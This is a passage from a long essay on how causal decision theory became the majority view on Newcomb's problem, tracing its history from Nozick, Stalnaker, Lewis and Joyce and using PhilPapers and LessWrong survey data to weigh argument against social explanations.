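# How causal decision theory became the standard view in philosophy, and how far social factors explain the divide over Newcomb's problem

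## Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory and what needs explaining

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Since 1969 the disagreement has centred on Newcomb's problem, in which one way of choosing the probabilities favours leaving a visible thousand dollars behind and another favours taking it. Most philosophers who specialise in decision theory would take the money. Philosophers in general lean the same way, but only slightly, and on LessWrong, an online forum close to the field of AI safety, nearly everyone with an opinion would leave it.

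Perhaps the specialists are right, since they have thought about the problem longest. Or perhaps hiring, teaching and publishing in philosophy departments have produced a majority that the arguments alone would not have. Similar social factors may explain why the opposite view is popular on LessWrong.

### The problem and its arithmetic

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. You know all of this.

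| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that writers on the problem often omit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. You have ample time to think after it has filled the boxes, and you care only about the money from this one round. With further rounds, even a committed two-boxer would have an ordinary reason to build a reputation for taking one box.

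Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good you should expect the outcome to be given that you perform it. Write Cr for your credence, or degree of belief, and let S range over the possible states of the world. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = sum over S of Cr(S|A) × V(A and S)

where Cr(S|A) is your credence in S on the supposition that you do A. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works the sum:

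- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it would recommend one-boxing for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. There are several formulations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the one due to the philosopher David Lewis:

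U(A) = sum over K of Cr(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. The formula uses your unconditional credence in K, rather than your credence in K given A, so your act cannot count as evidence about things it cannot affect. Only two hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, that the million is there whatever you do or that it is absent whatever you do. If your credence in the first is p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p.

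Someone who fully expects to two-box therefore puts p at 1%. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 to her under both CDT and EDT, while one-boxing is worth $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT. So the two theories differ only in what they imply she should expect if she were to one-box, which she does not plan to do.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli 2023) describes this as choosing the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave. FDT recommends one-boxing because a good prediction of your choice depends on what your procedure outputs.

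### Dominance, and "why ain'cha rich?"

The case for two-boxing rests on dominance, the principle that you should choose an act that does better than the alternatives in every possible state, provided your choice doesn't affect which state you are in. The million is already in the box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see inside the opaque box and wanted you to get the most money would tell you to take both in either case. The proviso is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He goes wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance does apply in Newcomb's problem, because your choice can't change what the predictor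 has already done.

Two-boxers also point to less fanciful cases with the same structure. Suppose a medical condition causes both an illness and a liking for some pleasant, harmless habit. Indulging is bad news about your health, but abstaining would not make you healthier. In *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, Lewis (1988) calls the policy of abstaining in such cases "managing the news" and considers it irrational. Most people who hear the medical version seem to find this plausible, including some who would one-box.

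One-boxers reply that they predictably end up richer. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and almost everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. If following a theory of rational choice predictably leaves people poorer when money is all they want, something seems to be wrong with the theory. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, reports this as a taunt and answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get a million, because by the time they chose there was no million to be had. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If a predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, their wealth doesn't show that their choice is rational, just as a prize for holding false beliefs wouldn't show that those beliefs are true.

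Lewis did not think this settled anything. He asked whether one-boxers must grant that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to prosper, and reluctantly concluded that they need not. Imagine a predictor who announces that it will reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If people believe the announcement, making the rewarded choice becomes excellent news, which makes it rational by EDT's standard, so no such predictor is possible. People who follow EDT can never expect, when they choose, that the act EDT calls irrational will be the one rewarded. They can therefore keep treating riches as a mark of rationality without contradicting themselves. Lewis called the result a standoff. Since he helped develop CDT, his verdict is some evidence against the view that a knock-down argument produced the two-boxing majority.

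Later writers have tried to settle the dispute by asking whether it is fair to compare one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers'. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer protests that the one-boxer had more money in front of her. Among people whose boxes held the same amounts, two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead. The philosopher Arif Ahmed accepts that a fair comparison must hold opportunities equal, but he measures opportunities by what a person could reasonably hope for while deliberating. By that measure, everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are richer on average. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the 2018 collection that includes Ahmed's essay, Jack Spencer objects that you could improve someone's opportunities in Ahmed's sense just by deluding them. Spencer seems right about that, though a one-boxer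 can fairly answer that nobody in Newcomb's problem is deluded, since the evidence about the predictor is good.

Winnings are an unreliable standard for another reason. If both boxes are transparent, EDT also recommends taking both, as MacDermott and colleagues note, because once you can see the money, your choice gives you no further evidence about what the boxes contain. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so followers of EDT get a thousand dollars, like followers of CDT. Which disposition earns more also depends on which predictors you meet. In a case Wolfgang Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, people disposed to two-box do better than people disposed to one-box.

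### Three facts to explain

Nozick put the problem to friends and students and found them split almost evenly, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Most specialists today choose two boxes, and this is the most obvious thing to explain. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 73% of the 48 respondents who listed decision theory as a specialty chose two boxes (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*).

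But 21% of them chose one box. An equivalent survey in 2009 found that about a quarter did, in an even smaller group. So the majority has failed to persuade the minority over several decades. Any explanation of the majority view has to account for these people, who know the literature and still disagree. A proof would presumably have convinced nearly all of them, and a highly effective system of professional exclusion would have left few of them in academic jobs.

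Opinion also differs between communities. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that two-boxing led one-boxing by 39% to 31% among philosophers of all specialties in 2020. On LessWrong in 2012, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one. A cause could explain the specialists' majority but not this gap between communities, or the gap but not the majority.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

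Six explanations are worth taking seriously. Some of them imply that CDT is entrenched, meaning that it remains the standard view for reasons other than the strength of the arguments for it.

| Explanation | How it would produce the pattern | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Better arguments | People who study the dispute closely find one side's case stronger | People with nothing at stake move the same way after studying both sides, whoever teaches them |
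| Self-selection | People who already hold a view find a group that shares it congenial, and join or stay | The difference shows up before anyone takes a course or reads the forum |
| Training | Teachers and textbooks present one view as the default | Views follow the department or syllabus, even among people who know the same arguments |
| Conformity | People adopt, or profess, the view they see around them | Answers shift when people learn what the majority thinks, or when they can answer anonymously |
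| Career incentives | Hiring committees, referees and promotion panels favour one view | Dissenters with equally good records do worse |
| Different questions | Groups understand "what should you do?" differently, or picture different predictors | Rewording the problem narrows the gap |

Several of these explanations predict the same pattern in a simple survey. Carl Shulman (2013), in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, pointed out that in the 2009 figures philosophy undergraduates with an opinion divided about evenly, while faculty leaned towards two-boxing and specialists leaned further. This could be because people gradually learn the correct answer, because one-boxers drop out at each stage, or because each stage brings more contact with teachers who two-box. The effects of arguments and training are especially hard to separate because students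 get both in the same seminars. A useful study would compare students who learned the same material from a convinced one-boxer with those who learned it from a convinced two-boxer.

Following the same people over time helps with part of this, since it separates philosophers changing their minds from newcomers replacing older philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of philosophers who responded in both 2009 and 2020, and across the survey's questions most of the shifts were under two percentage points. If that holds for Newcomb's problem, most of the sorting happens before people get permanent jobs, which makes late conversion by argument a less likely source of the majority. However, these are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

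Part of the disagreement may be only apparent, because people may be answering different questions. Defenders of CDT can agree that, before the predictor makes its forecast, it would be rational to become the sort of person who one-boxes. They deny only that one-boxing is rational once the boxes have been filled. Someone who hears "what should you do?" as a question about what sort of person to be may therefore say "one box" without contradicting them. People may also have different predictors in mind. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, so you could not tell whether you were the real chooser or the simulation, and CDT itself would then recommend taking one box. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* found a one-boxing majority among lay people in one study and a two-boxing majority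 in a second, and suggests that the second study did more to rule out the idea that a choice could cause the earlier prediction.

The same tests apply to LessWrong. Shulman, a one-boxer himself, pointed out that almost everything posted there on decision theory either argued for one-boxing or assumed it, that the readers had less philosophical training than professional philosophers, and that opinion might shift if academic two-boxers made their case on the site or the social pressure eased. He also gave the arguments some credit, guessing that new graduate students would move towards one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect each other's code. But he doubted that this reading would shift those with a view from favouring two boxes by almost three to one to favouring one box by nine to one.

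## How causal decision theory became the standard view, 1969 to 1999

When Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, nobody had yet formulated causal decision theory (CDT). Most philosophers knew decision theory from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), whose rule philosophers now call evidential decision theory (EDT). One of CDT's founders, evidently Brian Skyrms, gives this account in the *Preface to this edition* (2016) to a reissued book on the dispute. CDT therefore began as a challenger to EDT. Its supporters may later have kept it in place through hiring or teaching, but they had no such influence in the early 1970s, so something else has to explain how the theory got started.

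### Nozick's ballplayer and Stalnaker's letter

Nozick saw an obvious way to dissolve his puzzle, which was to allow dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise to maximise expected utility using conditional probabilities. This rule favours one-boxing.

Nozick rejected the proposal because of a case in which a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a scholarly temperament. T had neither. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to playing professional baseball. But choosing the academic career would suggest that S was his father and that he will die young, so he decides to play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The identity of the man's father was fixed long ago, and his choice of career can only change his estimate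 of it. Nozick concluded that dominance applies whenever acts don't influence the states, even if the acts are evidence about the states. This is the central idea of CDT, though Nozick had no account of expected utility to go with it.

Nozick retold the case in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Gardner gave him to answer readers' letters. Of the first 148 letter writers, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured two, and 22 recommended cheating or thought the set-up impossible. One-boxers were therefore 71% of those who picked a side. Newcomb was also a one-boxer, according to Slate. Neither these letters nor the even split among Nozick's friends and students suggests a two-boxing majority at the start, though people who write to magazines are not a random sample.

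Nozick was also careful about what his example could prove. He wrote that finding a similar easy case isn't enough to settle a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. He thought anyone who offered such a parallel should explain why the hard case seems harder. Two-boxers have relied on medical parallels ever since, so his warning applies to much of the later debate.

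The missing account of expected utility came in a private letter. On 21 May 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis that he had just discovered Nozick's puzzle, and he proposed a change to the formula. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, defined the expected utility of an act A as

u(A) = sum over i of P(A > S_i) × u(S_i)

where the S_i are the possible outcomes and A > S_i is the conditional "if I did A, S_i would result". Jeffrey's rule has the conditional probability P(S_i|A) in that place. Stalnaker's reason was that deliberation compares what would happen if you did one thing with what would happen if you did another. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich" would treat that as a reason to act.

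His own example was a man deciding whether to smoke. The man thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer goes with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer. Under Jeffrey's rule, the full difference of 15 percentage points counts against smoking. Under Stalnaker's rule, all 15 points count if smoking is the cause, and none count if the gene is. Since the man thinks the two explanations equally likely, he should treat smoking as raising his risk by 7.5 points. The same rule therefore covers causal links, mere correlations and mixtures of the two.

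Stalnaker reported that he first felt there was only one rational choice in Newcomb's problem, the dominant one, and then noticed that his formula gave the same answer. Philosophers often and legitimately work this way, but it means that CDT's agreement with the two-boxing intuition is weak evidence for CDT, because matching that intuition was part of the theory's purpose. People who didn't share the intuition had less reason to want a new formula.

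### Probabilities of conditionals

The letter stayed unpublished for years. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed its proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which circulated from Northwestern University in January 1976 and appeared in a collection in 1978. They started from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each possible act, what would happen if he performed it. The paper kept both formulas. An act's "value", V, uses conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Its "utility", U, uses the probabilities of conditionals and measures how well the act would serve your goals. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them with distinguishing causal from evidential decision theory.

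The difference between the two kinds of probability is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. With a 99% accurate predictor, your credence that the million is in the box is 0.99 given that you one-box and 0.01 given that you two-box. But your choice can't move the money, so the conditionals "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" are each true exactly when the million is there. The probability of each is therefore your unconditional credence that it is there. When we calculate expected utility with these probabilities, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and dominance no longer conflicts with expected utility.

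This works only on one reading of "would". Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a perfect predictor and someone who has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. It sounds true that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have a million, but it also sounds true that the prediction would have been the same and she would have nothing. Causal theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything her choice doesn't influence. Lewis said explicitly that two-boxers find only this kind of counterfactual persuasive, and that one-boxers go by the indicative "if I take one box I will be a millionaire".

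A later defence of one-boxing, *Two-boxing is irrational*, doubts that English conditionals always work as causal theorists require, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they want. That concession seems right. Stipulating a reading defines U but doesn't show that a rational person should maximise it. To show that, the founders needed cases like Nozick's ballplayer and the idea that you should disregard whatever you can't affect when making a decision. A one-boxer can accept all the mathematics and still reject that idea.

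### Several versions with one core

The new formula had a technical weakness. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper had to assume that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would bring. Gallow shows why with a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. If you never take the bet, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Each gets probability zero, so the formula gives a terrible bet the same value as declining it.

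In *Causal Necessity* (1980), Skyrms avoided the difficulty by not using conditionals, whose ambiguity he distrusted. For each full specification K of the factors you can't influence, he calculated the act's expected value with ordinary conditional probabilities, then averaged the results, weighting each by your unconditional credence in K. Lewis's 1981 formula, which uses dependency hypotheses, has almost the same form. Lewis built his hypotheses out of conditionals about chances, which also avoid the difficulty, because it is a fact that the coin's chance of heads would be one half even though there may be no fact about how it would land.

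Lewis's main purpose in that article was to show that the causal theorists "share one common idea", as Lewis put it. A short derivation shows why he was right in the simplest case. Suppose each K settles which outcome every act would bring. Your credence that A would lead to outcome O is then your total credence in the Ks on which it does. Multiply by the value of O, add up over all the outcomes, and you have counted each K exactly once:

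sum over O of Cr(A > O) × V(O) = sum over K of Cr(K) × V(A and K)

The left side is Gibbard and Harper's formula, and the right side is Lewis's. Gallow shows that Skyrms's version, Jordan Howard Sobel's version (already in circulation), and James Joyce's later version also agree with Lewis's under further assumptions about chance.

Gallow thinks Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce also wanted to keep their faction from splitting over the analysis of causation, so they stated the theory in terms that people with different analyses could all accept. Joyce wrote that causal theorists had worked hard to minimise the differences among their formulations, which is some evidence of coalition-building from the texts themselves. The formulations are also mathematically equivalent, so the unity wasn't only strategic. By 1981 a newcomer could think of CDT as one theory with one name, which presumably made it easier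 to teach and adopt.

Newcomb's problem came to look more important at about the same time. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoners' dilemma, the best-known example in game theory, consists of two Newcomb problems side by side. Each prisoner can betray the other or stay silent, and each is better off betraying, no matter what the other does. If the two think alike, each one's choice is also evidence about the other's. Anyone who accepted Lewis's argument could no longer dismiss Newcomb's problem as an unrealistic story about boxes.

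### Evidentialists who took both boxes

The most prominent defenders of Jeffrey's approach did not defend one-boxing. They argued that evidential reasoning, done properly, also recommends taking both boxes.

Jeffrey introduced ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when you assume that your final decision is to do it. Applying this test requires separating the decision from the act, so that you can ask what would happen if you decided on one act and then performed the other. We can assume that the predictor tracks your decision with 99% accuracy, and that a last-moment slip would tell you nothing more about the prediction.

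| | You then take one box | You then take both |
|---|---|---|
| You have decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| You have decided on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Once you have decided to one-box, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, so the decision fails the test of still looking best after you have made it. A decision to two-box passes, so the calculation gives the causal theorist's answer using only conditional probabilities.

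The problem is the assumption about slips. If the predictor foresees what you will actually do, slips included, then the act remains evidence about the prediction even after you have allowed for the decision, and the table no longer holds. Jeffrey came to see the doctrine as problematic, according to the abstract of a later paper by Joyce, listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Joyce thought Jeffrey's worries were not compelling, but he also argued that ratifiability arguments work only because they covertly rely on causal assumptions. That seems right for the version above, since the natural reason to expect the correlation to stop at the decision is a belief about what the predictor's forecast depends on.

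In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells instead tried to show that maximising conditional expected utility gives the same prescriptions as dominance and CDT, with less machinery. He argued that your act and the prediction are correlated because both are caused by your beliefs and desires before you choose. But you can know your own beliefs and desires. Once you do, your act tells you nothing more about the prediction, just as a falling barometer tells you nothing more about the coming storm if you already know the air pressure. Given your motives, the probability of a million is therefore the same whichever act you consider, so two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $1,000 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, archived 2010 version).

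Eells's argument depends on how well people know themselves, and a remark that Lewis made in 1981 against a different argument is a problem for this one too. Lewis observed that someone who is still deliberating must be unsure about his beliefs, his desires or the standard of rationality he will follow. If he knew all three completely, he would already know what he was going to do, and a probability conditional on the other act would be undefined. If he doesn't, his choice may reveal exactly what the predictor detected. Eells's argument is more convincing for the medical cases, where a gene presumably influences people through a craving they can feel, than for a predictor whose methods they don't know. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, examined two defences of this type in detail and also offered a general argument against any attempt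 to reconcile Jeffrey's theory with CDT.

In 1986, Huw Price made points similar to Eells's. Both disputed the claim that decision theory needs causal notions, and an evidentialist who accepts their arguments can take both boxes.

Paul Horwich also objected to CDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), he argued that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the matter, because causal and evidential decision theory agree about them. He then gave four reasons against CDT: it is more complicated, it implies that in some situations every available act is irrational, it has an arbitrary bias about time, and it separates what you ought to do from what you ought to hope for, since a two-boxer should hope to discover that she is someone who takes one box.

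Causal theorists could accept most of this. Stalnaker had already accepted something close to the last point, writing that after taking both boxes you should bet that the million isn't there and still have no reason to wish you had chosen differently. The second reason became more important later, because counterexamples published from 2007 on use cases where each act looks wrong once you have settled on it. Horwich's remark about intuition is stronger when combined with Eells's argument. If EDT gives the sensible answer in the medical cases, those cases no longer count against it, and Newcomb's problem has to serve as a counterexample without their support, even though intuitions about it are divided.

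### What Joyce's theorem supplied

EDT did have one advantage that both camps recognised. The mathematician Ethan Bolker had proved a representation theorem that served Jeffrey's theory. A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising a given kind of expected utility. One typical condition is transitivity, which requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Such theorems matter because the demand to maximise expected utility is hard to assess as a whole, and a theorem breaks it down into constraints on preference that people can examine one at a time. Joyce (1999) wrote in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of his book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, that the lack of an adequate theorem had always been CDT's "main foundational shortcoming" and seemed to count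 strongly in favour of the evidential side.

The word "adequate" matters because CDT already had some foundations, though Joyce wanted something more general. Brad Armendt worked on them in his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), and later published a representation theorem for CDT (Armendt 1986). The founder who wrote the 2016 preface adds that, on the right reading, the much older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage already counts as causal decision theory.

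He took as basic the notion of how probable and how desirable things are *under a supposition*. Write P^A(W) for the probability of a possible world W on the supposition that you do A. The value of A is then

sum over W of P^A(W) × V(W)

You can suppose that you do A in two ways. If you add A to your beliefs as though you had learned it, P^A is the ordinary conditional probability and the formula is that of evidential decision theory (EDT). If you instead ask how things would be if you did A, the formula is that of causal decision theory (CDT). Joyce's theorem covers the general form of the formula, so it supports both theories.

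That removed CDT's handicap but didn't give it an advantage, because the theorem doesn't settle which kind of supposition to use when you choose. Joyce didn't claim that it does. Joyce's *Preface* (1999) says one lesson of the work is that the two theories differ less in their deep foundations than people usually think. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elected Joyce in 2024, has a profile titled *James Michael Joyce* that credits the book with having "resolved doubts about the theory". The book did resolve doubts about whether CDT had respectable formal foundations, but one-boxers had a different doubt, and the theorem gives them no reason to drop it.

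### Editors, teachers and colleagues

The founders were a small, well-connected group. Stalnaker sent his idea to Lewis in a letter, one of the theory's founding texts, which eventually appeared in *Ifs*, a volume that Stalnaker edited with Harper and Glenn Pearce. Another founding text, Gibbard and Harper's paper, directly follows the letter, and the volume also includes Lewis's *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). *Ifs* gave the founders a convenient place to publish, but this is no evidence that anyone kept opponents out of print. Lewis's two articles of 1981 appeared in general philosophy journals, and Jeffrey published a defence of his own theory in *Synthese* the same year.

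A shared research interest probably mattered more than friendship. Stalnaker had published a theory of conditionals in 1968, and by 1973 Lewis was arguing for a very similar theory of counterfactuals. People who had just built a precise tool for talking about what would happen were well placed to notice that decision theory could use it. This intellectual influence helps explain why CDT came from this group and took the form it did, but not why philosophers with no stake in conditionals came to agree.

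Most of the other links show only that people were in contact. Lewis gave the talk behind *Why Ain'cha Rich?* at a November 1978 conference in Pittsburgh on "Conditional Expected Utility", the quantity evidentialists use, and in the paper he answers an objection that someone raised in discussion. Horwich thanked Jeffrey and Eells for comments on his 1985 paper rejecting causal decision theory, but he also thanked Gibbard, Lewis, Skyrms and Sobel, who defended the theory. Acknowledgements are therefore a poor measure of who had persuaded whom, though Horwich's do show that a critic could get a careful reading from the people he was criticising.

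Teaching is a more plausible channel, and there is one clear case. Joyce took his doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1991, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *James Michael Joyce* lists his advisers as Lawrence Sklar and Allan Gibbard. Gibbard, a founder of CDT, thus supervised the philosopher who later gave the theory its most general foundation, and the two went on to write about it together. Gibbard very likely influenced Joyce's choice of topic. It is harder to know whether he also persuaded Joyce that CDT was right, because a student who already found CDT attractive would have had good reason to seek him out.

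Gibbard's own education is a reason not to assume that views pass from supervisor to student. In an interview with Adler and Weymark (2021), in *Allan Gibbard*, he recalled that John Rawls, who supervised his Harvard thesis, took little interest in its subject and gave him hardly any guidance. Gibbard also credited Rawls with much of the profession's turn from utilitarianism towards Kant, which never convinced Gibbard himself. The numbers at Michigan are also small, with three doctoral students listed for Joyce in the Mathematics Genealogy Project. One such line of supervisors and students could influence a specialty with only a few dozen members, but it could hardly produce the majority by itself.

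Lewis's prestige may well have persuaded some readers to take CDT seriously, but there is no good evidence of how many. He was among the most admired philosophers of his generation, and Gallow, only half joking, now refers to the early papers as "sacred texts" by the theory's "founding fathers". That shows how specialists regard the papers today. To show that Lewis's standing changed opinion at the time, we would want to find people who deferred to him, but those who demonstrably engaged with him in the early 1980s, like Horwich, argued back. Lewis's students at Princeton also had the leading evidential theorist, Jeffrey, as a professor at the same university.

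Books and reference works show CDT gaining a fixed place in the curriculum. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's anthology *Decision, Probability and Utility* (1988) has a part titled "Causal decision theory" that reprints Gibbard and Harper's paper and Lewis's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on CDT presents conditional probability as a "handy" first suggestion that turns out to be unsatisfactory, and it discusses one-boxing under objections. The wording was nearly the same in 2010 as it is now. An entry about CDT can reasonably start from CDT, but a student who met the subject there would learn one-boxing as an objection to the two-boxing position. Michael Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, a recent textbook chapter, similarly moves from Savage to Jeffrey and then to Jeffrey's troubles with Newcomb's problem, and suggests that CDT handles the problem better. Works like these may help to maintain the majority,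 but the encyclopedia and the textbook came too late to have created it.

### When the majority formed

The philosopher Thomas Kelly has remarked that opinion moved towards two-boxing after the early years. The shift is hard to date because nobody systematically polled philosophers on the question until 2009. The surviving evidence from before then is how people described the dispute in passing.

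| Year | Source | How it describes the state of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Lewis | It is "controversial" that betrayal is the rational choice in the prisoners' dilemma |
| 1981 | Lewis | Decision theory "in its best-known form" is noncausal, and many who understand the issues well disagree with him about Newcomb problems |
| 1982 | Eells's *Preface* | There is a "current philosophical controversy" |
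| 1983 | *Rational Decision Theory* | Theories like Jeffrey's "have come under attack" |
| 1985 | Horwich | Two points of view conflict, and ordinary intuition can't decide between them |
| 1999 | Joyce | EDT is CDT's "main competitor" |

In 1981 a leading causal theorist wrote as a reformer of the best-known theory. By 1999 another, Joyce, could write as the defender of an established theory with a rival. The contrast suggests that CDT had gained ground, but any advocate might call the other side the competitor, and Joyce still thought that CDT had a gap in its foundations. *The foundations of causal decision theory*, a review of Joyce's book, recommended it for graduate courses on "the standard decision theory", but the phrase may refer to expected utility theory in general. *Two-boxing is irrational* states plainly that many philosophers, perhaps most, favour two-boxing, but it appeared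 too late to help date the change. The safest conclusion is that CDT became the standard view among specialists sometime between the mid-1980s and 2009.

The two-boxing verdict seems to have spread among decision theorists earlier than causal decision theory (CDT) did. Jeffrey, whose rule was the main target, thought that CDT gave the right answer, according to the 2016 preface. By 1983 he and Eells were both trying to derive two-boxing from evidential premises. If they had found one-boxing defensible, they would have had good professional reason to defend it, because that would have saved Jeffrey's original rule without repairs. Their concession is the best evidence from these years that the case for two-boxing persuaded people on its merits. But it is evidence about only a handful of experts, and it doesn't explain why the philosophers who trained after them mostly adopted the causal theory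 as well as the verdict.

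## What surveys and experiments show about who takes which side

Most specialists already chose two boxes by the time of the first large survey in 2009, so surveys can show how large that majority is and which groups don't share it, but not how it formed. They also make some explanations of who takes which side harder to believe.

### Philosophers in 2009 and 2020

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed 931 faculty members in 2009. According to its *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 198 (21.3%) favoured one box, and 441 (47.4%) gave some other answer. The 31 specialists were more decided. Of these, 19 (61.3%) favoured two boxes, 8 (25.8%) favoured one, and 4 gave some other answer.

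For 2020, PhilPeople's *Survey Results* list 1,071 respondents behind the 39% to 31% lead for two boxes. The 48 specialists split 73% to 21%.

The apparent ten-point rise in one-boxing among philosophers between 2009 and 2020 comes entirely from how the two surveys counted people who didn't know the problem. The 2009 survey counted them as "other". In 2020 PhilPeople excluded 714 respondents who skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it. They made up 40% of everyone who took the survey, a larger share than was excluded from any other main question. Including them lowers the 2020 figures to 23% for two boxes and 19% for one, both below the 2009 figures.

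For philosophers, the table counts only those who picked a side, which makes the comparison fairer. It also includes two groups from Carl Shulman's 2013 post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, which is also the source of the 2009 specialist figures.

| Group | Number who picked a side | One-boxers among them | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 75 | 53% | 42% to 64% |
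| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 490 | 40% | 36% to 45% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | about 750 | 44% | 41% to 48% |
| Specialists, 2009 | 27 | 30% | 16% to 48% |
| Specialists, 2020 | 45 | 22% | 13% to 36% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 804 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The intervals show roughly how far chance alone could have moved each figure if the respondents were a random sample of their group. People chose whether to answer, so the sample wasn't random and the real uncertainty is larger.

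There is no good evidence that the views of either specialists or philosophers generally shifted between 2009 and 2020. One-boxing appeared to fall from 30% to 22% among specialists, but the samples are so small that the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 28 points to a rise of about 14. Each specialist who picked a side in 2009 accounts for almost four percentage points of that year's result. Among philosophers generally, one-boxing rose by four points, with a margin of error of nearly six. PhilPeople also warns against comparing these results with those of 2009, because the surveys covered different populations, and dropping the undecided doesn't fix that.

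The 2009 survey did not establish that specialists differ from other philosophers, because the gap was 11 points with a margin of error of 18. In 2020 the gap was 22 points with a margin of error of 13, which is the first decent evidence that specialists are more inclined to two-box. The 2020 survey is also good evidence that most specialists two-box, since the upper end of the interval for the share who one-box is little more than a third.

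The two-boxing lead among philosophers in general is less secure. In 2020, about 84 more people chose two boxes than one, while about 330 who knew the problem gave another answer, such as being undecided. If those 330 had to choose and clearly favoured one box, the lead would disappear.

### From student to specialist

Self-selection and training both predict that two-boxing will be more common among faculty than among undergraduates, and more common still among specialists. A simple calculation shows how large each effect would have to be to account for the whole difference alone.

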